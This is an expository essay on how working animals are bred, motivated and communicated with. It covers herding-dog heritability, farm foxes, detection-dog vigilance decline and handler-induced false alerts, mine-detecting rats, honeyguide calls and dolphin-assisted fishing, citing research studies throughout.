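Suppose a breeder scores dogs from 0 to 5 for how strongly they stare at sheep, and breeds only from dogs whose scores average one point above their generation's mean. With a heritability of 0.3, the pups will average 0.3 points above the previous generation. Ten generations of equally strict selection would raise the average by three points if heritability stayed the same.

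Heritabilities of about that size do turn up in herding dogs. Arvelius, Malm and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring herding behavior in Border collie*, analysed scores that the Swedish Sheepdog Society collected between 1989 and 2003. A first scoring system covered 17 traits in 1,663 dogs, with heritabilities from 0.14 to 0.50 and an average of 0.30. A second covered 19 traits in 951 dogs, and the average fell to 0.16. Strandberg and Arvelius, in *Genetics of behavior traits in dogs*, give figures for individual traits, including these:

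| Trait | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which sheep start to move away from the dog | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Eye | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Balance | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Outrun (the run out around the flock) | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Grip (biting) | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The dogs' genes had not changed much between the two systems, but the judges were asked different questions. Under the first system, they estimated the distance trait in metres. Under the second, they chose among descriptions such as "needs to go rather close", and for many traits they scored how desirable the behaviour was. Strandberg and Arvelius think the change in questions accounts for most of the drop, though they also mention less qualified judges and a more selected group of dogs.

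Competition results are an even worse guide for breeding. Horn (2015), in *Genetic analysis of sheepdog trials in Norway*, started with 45,732 results from 3,841 Border Collies and found heritabilities between 0.010 and 0.056. In the example above, breeding from winners who scored a full point better would improve the pups' scores by about a twentieth of a point at most. Horn blamed the scoring, random influences on the results, or both, and proposed scoring elements of the hunting sequence alongside the usual trial marks. Breeders who simply bred from trial champions may have changed the breed's behaviour much less than they thought.

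Heritability within a breed shows that selection could work, but not that it produced the differences between breeds. Showing that requires comparing different breeds with similar upbringings. Coppinger and Feinstein's group came close by buying guarding-dog pups and Border Collies, several of them born on the same day, to control how the dogs grew up. Even without sheep or a shepherd in the pen, the collies stalked and chased one another and jumped at falling leaves and grasshoppers, while the guarding dogs lay in furry piles and chewed on each other.

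Geneticists have started to look for the DNA involved. In *Science Advances* in 2025, Hankyeol Jeong of Gyeongsang National University in South Korea and colleagues searched for genes that selection had favoured in herding dogs. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, they sequenced 91 dogs from 12 herding breeds, including 15 Border Collies, and compared them with 91 non-herding breeds. They looked up the favoured genes in a catalogue of human studies that link genes to traits, to see what the genes might do. The herding breeds showed signs of selection in genes associated in people with intelligence and with educational attainment, which the researchers treated as a proxy for problem-solving with human help in dogs. In Border Collies, they singled out eight genes tied to memory, motor learning and social interaction. One, EPHB1, had many variants across the herding breeds, and working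 lines of Border Collie carried a distinct version associated with chasing and biting.

Inferring a dog's herding ability from a human's years of schooling is quite a leap. The researchers also had some evidence from dogs. They used owners' survey answers to check how EPHB1 related to behaviour in dogs of varied ancestry, according to an account by the research project Darwin's Ark, reposted on the blog DoggyMom. Even so, fifteen collies is a small sample, and in a closed breed a variant can become common by chance. Jeong called the evidence for selection "suggestive, not conclusive" in Cosmos. The candidate genes add to the case, but the heritabilities and the pups in the pen are stronger evidence.

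### The farm foxes

A herding dog is useless to a shepherd if it is terrified of people, so breeding also had to change how the animal responds to humans. The best-known evidence that breeding can do this comes from foxes. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms, and bred from those that showed the least fear when someone put a hand into the cage. People usually say that he started with wild foxes and within ten generations had animals that craved human attention and had floppy ears, curled tails and patched coats. Selecting for tameness alone seemed to have produced the other changes too.

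Lord, Larson and colleagues dispute much of this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019). The foxes came from stock that fur farmers in eastern Canada had been breeding since the late 1800s. Leo Frank, a fur-trade promoter, supplied 65 pairs to start the Russian industry in 1928. Geneticists tested 24 foxes from the experiment, and all had maternal DNA of Canadian origin. The Canadian farm foxes were unusually friendly, and a 1922 photograph shows Frank holding one of his in his arms. Farmers had reason to favour calm animals because docile ones seemed to breed better. Belyaev then picked especially calm foxes as founders. Some of the physical traits, including the white patches, had appeared on the Canadian farms decades earlier.

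The critics accept that the selected foxes became tamer, as ScienceAlert notes, but doubt that a standard set of physical changes comes with tameness. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published reply, concedes some points about the foxes' origins but objects that Lord and colleagues' criteria for such a set are too strict. Shepherds don't need sheepdogs to have floppy ears, so the dispute matters less to them than to biologists.

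Where the tameness came from does matter. Belyaev's selection seems to have concentrated tendencies already present among the foxes, which explains how it could work in ten generations. Lord and colleagues mention that Belyaev also tried wild river otters that were not used to people, but few of them bred in captivity and the experiment ended. Dog breeders may have been luckier. Researchers at the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) found that many of the genetic changes that define the main dog lineages also occur in modern wolves. Breeders could get a herding dog by strengthening some of the wolf's existing behaviours and weakening others, which is far easier than creating a new one.

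### Wolves raised like dogs

If the wolf already had the parts, it may also have had the ability to work with a partner. Researchers can test this by raising wolves and dogs the same way and giving them a job to do with a person.

Range, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2019), in *Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans*, tested cooperation with humans in 15 wolves and 12 mixed-breed dogs at the Wolf Science Center in Austria, all socialised with people from very early in life. A rope ran through a tray of food placed out of reach. If the animal and its human partner pulled both ends at once, the tray slid toward them, but if only one pulled, the rope came loose. The partner was the trainer the animal got on with best, who was not allowed to speak, gesture or look at the animal.

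The wolves succeeded in 61.5% of trials and the dogs in 49%, but individuals varied so much that species explained very little of the difference. Both did worse when the person arrived first and took the end the animal preferred. Fourteen of the 15 wolves responded at least once by stealing the person's end of the rope, but only two of the 12 dogs did. The wolves stole less as the sessions went on, probably because the person stopped cooperating whenever it happened.

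The more successful animals then worked with two trays ten metres apart. After the first tray, wolves set off for the second tray before the person did in 60% of trials, and dogs did in 35%. When the person went first, dogs followed closely 70% of the time and wolves 42%. Success rates were again similar. Range and colleagues conclude that dogs inherited their ability to cooperate from wolves, and that domestication reduced dogs' fear and then made them more deferential, so that they follow people's lead.

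This suggests that a good upbringing can make even a wolf a competent partner, at least with a trainer it knows and food on the tray. Breeding seems to have affected which partner gives way, a valuable change in a sheepdog, whose job includes lying down in front of sheep it would like to chase. However, none of these dogs was a working sheepdog, and meat on a tray is a different temptation from a running flock.

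Dogs also need to be raised around people, although thousands of years of breeding have apparently made them easier to befriend. Kathryn Lord, who also led the fox critique, studied pups that grew up in kennels with little or no human contact for their first eight weeks. Coppinger and Feinstein report that these pups tended to be very wary of people, much like wolves that haven't been intensively tamed.

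### A drive that the handler does not own

A falcon can leave to find prey elsewhere, but a sheepdog is mainly tempted by the flock it is already working. It can leave the partnership by continuing the chase after the handler has told it to stop. The 4-H guide advises owners to shut the dog in when they go out so that it doesn't start working on its own, and says that working dogs will act on their own and ignore the handler if they get the chance.

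An intrinsic reward makes unwanted behaviour harder to stop. A falconer who stops putting meat on the glove can expect the bird to stop coming to it, but a shepherd can't extinguish unauthorised chasing by withholding food, because the chase itself is the dog's reward. The shepherd has to prevent the chase by using a gate, giving a stop command or standing in the way, and the first two only help if someone planned for them beforehand.

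Guarding dogs can do badly when their drive doesn't match the job. Coppinger and Feinstein placed a hundred Castro Laboreiros, a Portuguese breed with a reputation for guarding flocks, with American sheep farmers. Only 20% became good guardians and the rest chased the sheep, whereas 70% of dogs from other guarding breeds became good guardians. Some pups from those other breeds also began to chase when very young. The researchers advised farmers to keep these pups where they could see and smell sheep but had no room to run, and the chasing often disappeared for lack of practice. The same treatment would ruin a sheepdog, because herding depends on the urge to chase.

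People put up with the risk because an ordinary dog can be trained to herd only up to a point. According to the 4-H guide, a dog with no herding instinct must learn all its obedience and direction commands before it meets any livestock, and can then do simple jobs around the farm. It never learns to manoeuvre in an open field as a herding breed does, and its owner can never leave it to work unsupervised because it doesn't understand what the commands are for. Someone has to prompt each response it has learned. A dog like Jess already tends to bring stray sheep back to the group, even in situations it hasn't been trained for.

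Selective breeding can change what an animal finds worth doing, and the next litter inherits much of that change but none of its parents' training. But breeding works slowly, on whole populations, and gives the breeder only rough control over what the drive attaches to. Maremmas that grow up with lambs usually stay with sheep for life without being trained to guard them. In the mountains of Abruzzo, however, Coppinger and Feinstein found a few that stayed in camp when the flock went out to graze. These dogs had apparently bonded as pups with the milk cans, which smelled of sheep, and they lay beside the cans and barked at anyone who came near.

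## What keeps a detection animal searching, and reporting truly, when there is usually nothing to find?

A sheepdog spends its working day near the flock it wants. A dog that searches airport luggage for explosives has learned that finding certain smells brings a ball or a treat, but it may search for 45 minutes at a time, week after week, without coming across any of them. Because the dog so rarely earns its reward, its searching fades. And when it does signal a find, which handlers call an alert, the handler often can't tell at that moment whether the dog is right.

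### How quickly searching fades

*A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, I* (Aviles-Rosa, DeChant and colleagues, 2023) treats detection as a chain of two behaviors. The dog searches, and finding the target smell rewards the searching. The dog then alerts, perhaps by sitting or holding its nose still, and a toy or food rewards the alert. If targets are rare, searching mostly goes unrewarded and should undergo extinction, but alerting should persist because it is still rewarded whenever the dog finds the smell. On this account, a dog could stop searching for explosives even though it still recognizes their smell.

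In a 2005 experiment by Gazit and colleagues, which Aviles-Rosa and colleagues summarise, dogs searched two similar paths, one with five targets and one with none. Within the first session on the empty path, they spent more of their time walking slowly instead of trotting or running. When the researchers later hid an explosive there, the dogs had trouble finding it, though they still searched the other path as well as before.

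Porritt, Shapiro and colleagues (2015) ran a longer test, reported in *Performance decline by search dogs in repetitive tasks, and mitigation strategies*. They trained 21 dogs to find three explosives and one harmless smell, then had them search a closed elementary school once or twice every weekday for six and a half weeks. Each search covered four rooms and 12 hidden samples, and the handlers didn't know what any sample was. Seven dogs encountered explosives, seven encountered only the harmless smell they had been trained to find, and seven encountered only distracting smells.

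*Vigilance of Detector Dogs in Repetitive Searches* (Angle and Waggoner, 2017) reports that the dogs with no targets to find searched much less thoroughly after only three searches. When the researchers then hid explosives in the school, those dogs detected 23% of them. According to Aviles-Rosa and colleagues, the dogs needed six searches with explosives present to catch up with the others. On training days away from the school, the last of them about a week before the test, they had done as well as the other two groups, so they had not forgotten the smells. A dog could therefore pass an examination at its training centre and still miss about three in four explosives in the building it guards.

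Aviles-Rosa and colleagues then measured the two links separately. They taught 18 shelter dogs to sniff three ports in a panel and hold their nose for four seconds in any port that smelled of smokeless powder, a propellant. The dogs worked in two nearly identical rooms, where at first 36 of every 40 trials had a target. The researchers cut that to 4 in 40 in one room for five days and kept it at 36 in the other.

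| Over the five days | Room with targets in 90% of trials | Room with targets in 10% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 94% | 47% |
| Trials that ran out before the dog had finished searching | 3% | 53% |
| Alerts when the dog did sniff the port with the target | 98% | 98% |

When the dogs put their noses in the right port, they recognised the powder as reliably as before, so nearly all the targets they missed were ones they never sniffed. Nine dogs stayed below 40% accuracy for all five days when targets were rare, but four were back at the training standard by the end. Every dog recovered in the first session after targets became common again.

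As is common in detection training, these dogs got no reward for searching all three ports and correctly finding no target. In the room with few targets, a thorough search therefore went unrewarded in 36 of 40 trials. If slacking counts as a form of leaving, the dogs were leaving a task that now rarely rewarded them.

Some misses have causes other than a lack of enthusiasm. *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches* describes 13 dog teams that found 27% of the explosives hidden in sealed parcels before a brief course of training, and 61% after it. The dogs were only moderately good at recognising the target smells at first, so more enthusiasm might not have helped them much.

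### Planted targets, rarer targets and free food

The most direct remedy is to hide something for the dog to find. In the school experiment, the dogs that met only the harmless smell ended up detecting explosives as well as the dogs that had met explosives all along. They didn't learn to look for the harmless smell and ignore the rest, as Porritt and colleagues had worried they might. But the researchers had also rewarded every dog for finding explosives on the two training days, so the experiment doesn't show how long a planted target would work without such reminders.

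The planted smell can be anything safe and unusual. *Calibrating canines* proposes a standard one that handlers could use where safety rules forbid real explosives. Somebody still has to hide and retrieve it, though, and *A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, II* (DeChant, Aviles Rosa and colleagues, 2023) notes that hidden packages can worry the public and that some private venues allow no targets at all.

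Another approach is to get the dog used to finding nothing. Animals that have been rewarded only some of the time keep responding longer once the rewards stop. In 2016 Thrailkill and colleagues showed that this holds for searching in a two-step sequence like a detection dog's, using rats that had to work one device, such as a chain, to "search" and another, such as a lever, to "alert". The decline in the rats' searching depended more on the number of unrewarded searches than on the time spent searching.

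DeChant, Aviles-Rosa and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing odor detection performance after training with progressively leaner schedules*, tested this on the 18 shelter dogs. Nine kept training with targets in 90% of trials. For the other nine, the researchers lowered the rate to 20% in steps of ten percentage points, taking each step only after two sessions at 85% accuracy or better. When targets then appeared in only 10% of trials for both groups, the dogs trained with the falling rate found 98% of them, while the others found 71%. These figures exclude Pumpkin, a dog whose performance collapsed in both rooms after training with the falling rate.

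DeChant and colleagues repeated the test with 23 certified explosives dogs and their regular handlers. At a target rate of 10%, the teams at first got only about two-thirds of the trials right. But these dogs seldom left a search unfinished, and instead made false alerts on 27% to 31% of trials. Most were working on a leash, and the handlers kept sending them back to boxes that needed another sniff. The researchers suspect that without the handlers, many of those trials would have ended as unfinished searches. If so, the handlers kept the dogs from visibly slacking but did not make them more accurate.

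After three days of training, false alerts fell to 8% among the dogs whose targets had become rarer, and to 17% among dogs that had trained with plentiful targets. Since the second group also improved, part of the improvement probably came from getting used to the equipment. Training with fewer targets is easy to adopt, but few handlers seem to do it. In an earlier survey of 38 professional handlers, 75% ran at most one search without a target in a training session. The researchers acknowledge that a dog that never finds anything at work will eventually stop looking however it was trained, so they suggest combining this training with planted targets.

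A handler might find it easier to give the dog an occasional treat regardless of what it has found. In the other 2023 paper, on free rewards, researchers tested this by feeding nine of the shelter dogs at the end of about two-thirds of trials, whether or not their answers were right. These dogs failed to finish 23% of their searches, compared with 49% for dogs without the free food, but they made false alerts on 26% of trials, compared with 8%. Accuracy hardly changed. The differences were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with nine dogs in a group. Still, the timing of the food suggests that the dogs may have taken it as a reward for whatever they had just done. The first three dogs got it as soon as a trial ended, and half their trials ended in a false alert. For the other six, the researchers added a five-second delay, and the rate was 19%.

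### Rewarding what nobody can check

Suppose a dog searches 1,000 bags, 10 of which contain a target. It finds 90% of the targets and alerts falsely on 5% of the other bags. That is fairly good performance, but it produces 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones. A handler who rewarded every alert would reward a false one about 85% of the time.

The general formula is

share of alerts that are true = (h × p) / (h × p + f × (1 − p))

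where p is the share of bags with a target, h is the share of targets the dog finds, and f is the share of other bags on which it alerts. With h at 90% and f at 5%, everything depends on p.

| Bags with a target, out of 1,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 810 | 5 | 99% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 1 | about 1 | about 50 | 2% |

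When nine in ten training trials have a target, a handler can reward every alert and do almost no harm. At an airport, where targets are rare, rewarding every alert mostly teaches the dog to alert whether or not it smells one. A dog that alerted at all 1,000 bags would collect 1,000 rewards, compared with 59 for a dog that reported honestly.

The obvious alternatives aren't much better. If the handler rewards no alerts, the dog's 9 correct ones go unrewarded along with its mistakes. If the handler opens each bag before deciding whether to reward the dog, any reward comes minutes late, when the dog is doing something else.

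Planted targets also help here, because the handler knows the right answer in advance only for the bags that contain them. Suppose the handler hides a harmless target in 20 of the bags and rewards alerts on those alone. A dog that finds 18 of them gets 18 rewards, none for a mistake. However, the scheme doesn't penalise false alerts, so a dog that alerted on every bag would get all 20 rewards. Penalising false alerts requires a further loss, as in the Texas laboratory, where a false alert ended the trial and the dog lost any chance of a treat in it.

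The 5% figure is a simplification that relies on bags being countable. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* explains that nobody can calculate a true false-alarm rate for a dog searching a building, because it could alert on any of countless spots.

The false-alert rate also depends on how badly the dog wants the reward. Adelaide University's *Hungry scent detection dogs more likely to 'cry wolf'* (2026) describes an experiment in which six dogs worked for treats either before or after breakfast. They identified the target about 90% of the time either way, but gave more false alerts when hungry. Tim Edwards of the University of Waikato compared the hungry dogs to a person who urgently needs lost keys and sees them in every small metallic object. The sample was very small and the dogs varied considerably, but hunger, which brings a falcon back to the glove,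 may be a poor way to motivate an animal that must report accurately. If hunger doubled the false-alert rate in the example to 10%, there would be 99 false alerts for the same 9 finds.

### When the handler expects a find

The handler can also make mistakes, because they decide what counts as an alert and usually have an opinion about where the target is.

Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested 18 police dog teams that searched for drugs, explosives or both. According to UC Davis (2011), where the researchers worked, the searches took place in a church that neither dogs nor handlers had visited. The researchers told the handlers that each of four rooms might hold up to three target scents, and that in two of the rooms a piece of red paper marked the scent's location. There were no drugs or explosives in any of the rooms. One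 room had only the paper, one had only decoys (sausage and tennis balls hidden to interest the dogs), one had the paper at the decoys and one had neither.

Each team searched every room twice, for a total of 144 searches. The handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them wrong. Rooms with red paper did not produce more alerts on average than rooms without it, but handlers reported more alerts at the spots marked with paper than anywhere else, even the spots with sausage and tennis balls. The handlers' beliefs seem to have influenced the alerts more than the dogs' interest did.

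In Germany in the early 1900s, people believed that a horse called Clever Hans could count. A professor named Pfungst worked out that the horse was reading the people around it. According to IAABC Foundation Journal's *How the Clever Hans Effect Leads to Errors in Canine Scent Detection*, Hans could perform only when he could see the face of someone who knew the answer. Even though Pfungst knew what the horse was doing, he couldn't suppress his own signals well enough to stop it. A police dog could likewise notice its handler slowing down or staring at a piece of red paper, and learn that sitting there brings a reward.

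But the church experiment can't show that the dogs did this, because an observer wrote down what the handlers called and nobody analysed what the dogs were doing. Some of the dogs may have responded to their handlers, as Hans did. Others may have just paused as usual, and a hopeful handler mistook the pause for an alert. Lit told UC Davis that researchers should repeat the study with video to look for hidden cues.

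Cynthia Otto, who runs a working dog centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that the handlers also felt duped. Lit called the study "a real career-ender" and could not get handlers to cooperate in further research. Police officers also argue that a dog that alerts on a car with no drugs in it may be smelling drugs that used to be there. That is plausible for cars, but less so for a church that the researchers chose because it was unlikely ever to have held drugs, and it doesn't explain why the alerts clustered around the paper.

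A more serious objection is that in normal police work, no researcher tells handlers where the drugs are. DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, ran a milder test without deception. They had 20 professional teams and 39 sport teams search three areas, the last of which was empty. They told half the handlers that there were exactly two targets and the rest nothing. The two groups made false alerts equally often.

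The experiment didn't really test the effect of handlers' beliefs, because the instructions apparently failed to change them. When the researchers asked the handlers afterwards how strongly they had expected a target in the last area, the two groups gave similar answers. It isn't surprising, then, that the instructions made no difference to false alerts. The study does show that false alerts are common without any deception. In the empty area, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams made at least one.

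The usual safeguard is a double-blind test, in which nobody present knows whether there are drugs to find or where they are. Fred Helfers, a retired police dog handler, designed one for an association in the Pacific Northwest that certifies police dogs. He rolls dice to decide where the drugs go, so sometimes several searches in a row have none. Some new teams failed such a run, Helfers told NPR, "because they didn't trust their dog." He thought the handlers had led the dog around the car too many times and seen an alert that wasn't there.

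Certifying a dog doesn't remove its handler's suspicions during a traffic stop. Gunnar Fulmer, a police dog handler in Washington state, told NPR that the dogs mainly confirm what officers already suspect, and that they alert about 99% of the time. Even if every driver had drugs, a dog that nearly always alerts would give an officer little new information. The officer also has little reason to want a different result. In most American states, an alert by a certified dog lets police search a car, and some departments keep the money they find. Andy Falco, a former police dog handler who testifies for defendants, wants departments to record how often they find nothing after an alert. Some of those alerts would be correct responses to lingering smells, but the records would at least show which teams are far worse than others.

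### Rats that eat only where someone knows the answer

APOPO, an organisation that trains African giant pouched rats to smell landmines, faces the same problem in a more dangerous place. The rats are too light to set off the mines. When a rat indicates a spot, its trainer can't know whether a mine is there until somebody checks.

In *Using trained Pouched Rats to detect land mines*, Poling, Beyene and colleagues (2011) report that the rats searched 93,400 square metres of Mozambique in 2009 and found 41 mines and 54 other explosive devices. People with metal detectors searched the same ground and found no mines that the rats had missed. The rats gave 0.33 false alarms per 100 square metres. This rate is low, but over the whole site it comes to roughly 308 false alarms, compared with 95 finds. A trainer who fed the rats for every indication would have been rewarding a mistake about three times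 out of four.

Withholding all food doesn't work either. Mahoney, in *Mine Detection Rats*, tested nine rats in 100-square-metre boxes containing either one mine or four. The rats found the mines reliably while they got food for it. When the food stopped, their accuracy fell fairly quickly, and it recovered slowly after the food came back. It fell less if the rats also had separate training sessions with rewards, as they do during actual demining. People know where the mines are on training ground because they buried them, so the rats can earn food for correct answers there and go without it on the minefield.

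That arrangement depends on the rat treating the two places alike. The dogs in the school did not do this, since two rewarded days elsewhere failed to keep them searching. Trainers can make the two places more alike by putting targets in known locations on the minefield itself. In *Reinforcement for Operational Mine Detection Rats*, Mahoney and Cox (2013) describe an inexpensive way of doing this that APOPO tried, contaminating patches of ground with TNT. The rats detected the patches accurately after the TNT had soaked in overnight, but less accurately as the days went by. A trainer can therefore reward a rat for finding a fresh patch without having to guess whether the rat is right.

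### Dolphins and sea lions in open water

The Navy's dolphins and sea lions work untethered at sea. According to the U.S. Department of War, they learn to find and bring back practice targets that Navy staff have put out. When a sea lion brings one back, the trainer can confirm the find in time to reward the animal, as with a planted smell. Checking a suspected mine on the seabed takes longer.

There is little data on animals that did not come back. The Navy says that only a few have failed to return, but it doesn't give the number of releases, so the rate can't be calculated, although it must be low. It also doesn't distinguish animals that chose to leave from those that got lost or died.

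Some of the dolphins that returned may have needed help. Dolphin Project, a campaign group, says that when a dolphin goes missing, the Navy sends out a search team with a "recall pinger", a device the dolphin can hear from a great distance. If the dolphin comes to it, the staff take off its snout band and feed it. Programme officials say the band is meant to stop dolphins from swallowing harmful objects. It may do that and also stop them from eating fish, which would make the trainer a dolphin's only source of food while it wore the band. That would give the trainer a stronger hold than a falconer has over a bird in flight.

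The officials also say that play motivates the animals more than food does, and that punishing them only makes them refuse. The animals may have little to leave for. Earth Island Institute, which wants the programme closed and the animals retired to seaside sanctuaries, considers those that have spent many years in captivity poor candidates for release into the wild.

A low desertion rate shows that something brings the animals back to the boat, whether fish, play, habit or the lack of anywhere better to go, but it is weak evidence of how hard they search while they are away. The dogs in the school turned up for every search, and their work's decline showed only because someone measured how thoroughly they sniffed and then hid explosives, some of which they missed.

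## How do partners with no shared language make themselves understood?

A detection dog has only one thing to report, and its handler can still misread it. A honey-hunter and a wild honeyguide have more to communicate, because each has to signal to the other that it is ready to look for bees, and they have to keep in touch on the way to the nest. They do this with a handful of sounds, which are the subject of some of the best experiments on signals between people and animals.

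### A call that honeyguides answer

Yao honey-hunters in northern Mozambique call for a honeyguide with a loud trill followed by a grunt, "brrr-hm". Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, compared this call with other, similarly loud sounds. According to Science News' *Humans, birds communicate to collaborate*, Spottiswoode walked with two Yao honey-hunters on 72 searches of 15 minutes each while a speaker played a recording every seven seconds. The recording was the honey-hunting call, a Yao person saying words such as their own name, or a dove.

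The call raised the chance that a bird would guide the party from about 33% to 66%, and the chance that it would show them a nest from 17% to 54%. Spoken words attracted guides no more often than the dove sound did, so the birds weren't simply reacting to a human voice. On these percentages, birds that began guiding led the party to a nest about four times in five when the speaker played the call, and about half the time when it played something else. The call may therefore help hold a bird's interest as well as attract it, but honeyguides joined only 30 of the walks, too few to be sure.

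The bird also signals to people, chattering to get their attention and then flying from tree to tree. *To Bees or Not to Bees* analyses recordings of 20 hunts that ended at bees' nests. In 17 of them, the bird switched to a different call near the nest, at an average distance of 63 metres. On arrival it falls silent and perches close by, and the person starts looking for bees. Of 77 honey-hunters interviewed for *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini*, 74 said they made sounds to keep the bird's attention while following it. Most whistled softly, and half of the whistlers used the same whistles on their livestock.

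### The local call works best

Hadza honey-hunters in northern Tanzania whistle a melody instead of trilling and grunting. Spottiswoode and Wood (2023), in *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides*, played both calls at both sites, along with a honey-hunter shouting his name. They made about 25 walks for each sound at each site.

| Sound from the speaker | Walks with a guide, Hadza area | Walks with a guide, Yao area |
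|---|---|---|
| Hadza whistle | 82% | 26% |
| Yao trill and grunt | 24% | 73% |
| Honey-hunter shouting his name | 26% | 50% |

The walks lasted 30 minutes in Tanzania and 15 in Mozambique, so only results in the same column are directly comparable. In both places, the local call worked best, and the foreign call worked no better than a shouted name.

Honeyguides seem to learn which call to answer, though the evidence comes from ruling out other explanations, since nobody followed a young bird as it learned. The researchers tested whether each call carries better in its home landscape by measuring how much every recording faded between 3 and 30 metres at both sites. The whistles carried best at both, and neither call had a home advantage. The birds can't simply be born liking both calls either, or they would have answered both in both countries. It's still unknown whether honeyguides learn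 the call from each other or each from its own experience. The urge to guide does seem to be innate, because young birds try it within weeks of leaving the nest.

The 50% figure for shouted names in Mozambique is odd. Spottiswoode and Wood suggest that almost anyone walking in that reserve may be interested in honey, so any human voice is a fair sign of a honey-hunter. In the Hadza area, many Datoga herders, who don't hunt honey, also use the bush. The explanation is plausible, but in the 2016 test in the same Mozambican reserve, spoken words attracted a bird on only a quarter of walks. With about two dozen walks per sound, the percentages can vary a lot by chance.

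### What makes a sound mean something

A convention, such as driving on the left, solves a coordination problem because everyone follows it, though another solution would have worked too. Spottiswoode and Wood model the honey-hunters' call as a convention. The hunter picks one of two calls to make, and the bird picks one to answer. If their choices match, each gets the payoff from cooperating, M; otherwise each gets the smaller payoff from searching alone, L.

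Suppose a share q of the hunters in an area whistle and the rest trill. A bird that answers only whistles gets qM + (1 − q)L on average, and a bird that answers only trills gets (1 − q)M + qL. Answering whistles is better when q is more than one half. The same calculation applies to a hunter choosing a call for a population of birds. Once most of one side has settled on a call, the other side does best to adopt it, and after that nobody gains by changing alone.

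The cost of changing can be large. In earlier fieldwork, Hadza hunters found 3.3 nests an hour with a honeyguide's help and 0.5 without it. Combining those rates with the response rates in Tanzania gives the expected number of nests an hour for each call:

whistling: 0.81 × 3.3 + 0.19 × 0.5 ≈ 2.8

trilling: 0.24 × 3.3 + 0.76 × 0.5 ≈ 1.2

A Hadza hunter who used the Yao call to call honeyguides would find less than half as many bees' nests as with the Hadza call. Honey-hunters also say that switching calls would make them find fewer nests. Most learned their call from their fathers or other elders.

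Neither the hunter nor the honeyguide has to work out what the other is thinking. The hunter needs to know that the whistle brings birds, and the bird that it tends to lead to wax. The philosopher David Lewis thought human conventions rest on people expecting each other to conform, but reinforcement is enough for the bird's side of this convention, because a honeyguide that has eaten after following whistlers will go to the next whistle whatever it believes about the whistler.

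Conventions needn't be entirely arbitrary. Hadza men also hunt game while they look for honey, and some say they whistle because it makes them sound like birds. The Yao hunters don't hunt mammals on these trips and want to avoid surprising elephants, so a loud, obviously human noise may suit them. Spottiswoode and Wood didn't test either idea.

### A sheepdog's few words

A sheepdog's commands are conventions between one handler and one dog, and the basic list is short. Many handlers use the same traditional words, but the choice of sounds doesn't matter, so a shepherd working two dogs at once can give each its own set of whistles.

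| Command | What the dog should do | What the dog has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Come-bye" | Circle the sheep clockwise | How wide to run without scattering them |
| "Away" | Circle them anticlockwise | The same |
| "Walk up" | Move toward the sheep | How fast, and which animal to press |
| "Look back" | Leave these sheep and fetch others | Where the others are |
| "Lie down" | Stop | Very little |
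| "That'll do" | Leave the sheep and return | Very little |

None of these six words describes how to move a flock, but a dog that already wants to gather sheep can do a lot with them. If a ewe is about to bolt, the dog on the spot can see it before the shepherd 300 metres away could find a word for it.

Having so few commands becomes a problem when the dog's judgement is wrong. A shepherd who knows that the ground beyond the gate is boggy has no command that tells the dog so. The shepherd can only stop the dog, turn it, start it again and hope that the sheep miss the soft patch.

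### Fishers who watch for a dolphin's back

In Laguna, in southern Brazil, bottlenose dolphins signal to fishers when to cast their nets. The dolphins drive schools of mullet toward a line of fishers standing in murky water. The fishers can't see the fish, so they watch the dolphins. *The ability of artisanal fishers to recognize the dolphins they cooperate with* (Da Rosa, Hanazaki and colleagues, 2020) lists four movements that fishers treat as the signal to cast: a slap of the tail, a slap of the head, a show of the back, and a partial rise out of the water.

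For *Synchronous human–dolphin foraging increases fishing success despite prey unpredictability* (2026), Machado, Daura-Jorge and colleagues watched the main fishing beach for 14 days in 2018. Fishers cast their nets on a dolphin's cue 280 times and caught 1,658 of the 1,921 mullet this way, about six each time. They caught just over one each time on the other 220 occasions, when there were no dolphins, no dolphin gave a cue, or the fishers cast too late or too far from the cue.

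The researchers used underwater sonar to count the mullet, because dolphins might give more cues when there are more fish, and the fishers would have done well on those days anyway. Casting on cue affected the catch about 2.4 times as strongly as the number of fish did. But the researchers compared hourly totals, so within a given hour the cue may help mainly by marking the few seconds when a school is within reach, which is what a fisher wants from it.

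The catch can't show whether a dolphin arches its back for the fishers' benefit or because that is how it dives at a school of fish. This matters little to the fishers in practice, as long as the movement keeps predicting fish. The fishers also seem to share knowledge of the movements more than of the individual dolphins. Da Rosa and colleagues showed 38 fishers photographs of dorsal fins. The fishers recognised most of them, but two fishers gave the same dolphin the same name only 13% of the time on average.

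### Asking a horse about its blanket

Most signals from people to working animals are orders, but a Norwegian team led by Cecilie Mejdell taught horses to signal whether they wanted to wear a blanket. EarthSky's *How to ask a horse what it wants* describes the training, which the team published in 2016. The horses first learned to touch a white board with the muzzle. They then learned that someone would put a blanket on them if they touched a board with a horizontal bar and take it off if they touched one with a vertical bar, and that touching a blank board changed nothing. Trainers practised with them in different weather so that the horses could feel the effects of each choice. Finally, the horses chose freely, and the trainers treated no choice as wrong.

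On a sunny day of about 22°C, all ten horses wearing blankets asked to have them taken off, and the twelve without blankets stayed without them. On a rainy day of about 7°C, all ten kept their blankets on, and ten of the other twelve asked for one. The remaining two asked for one on a colder day.

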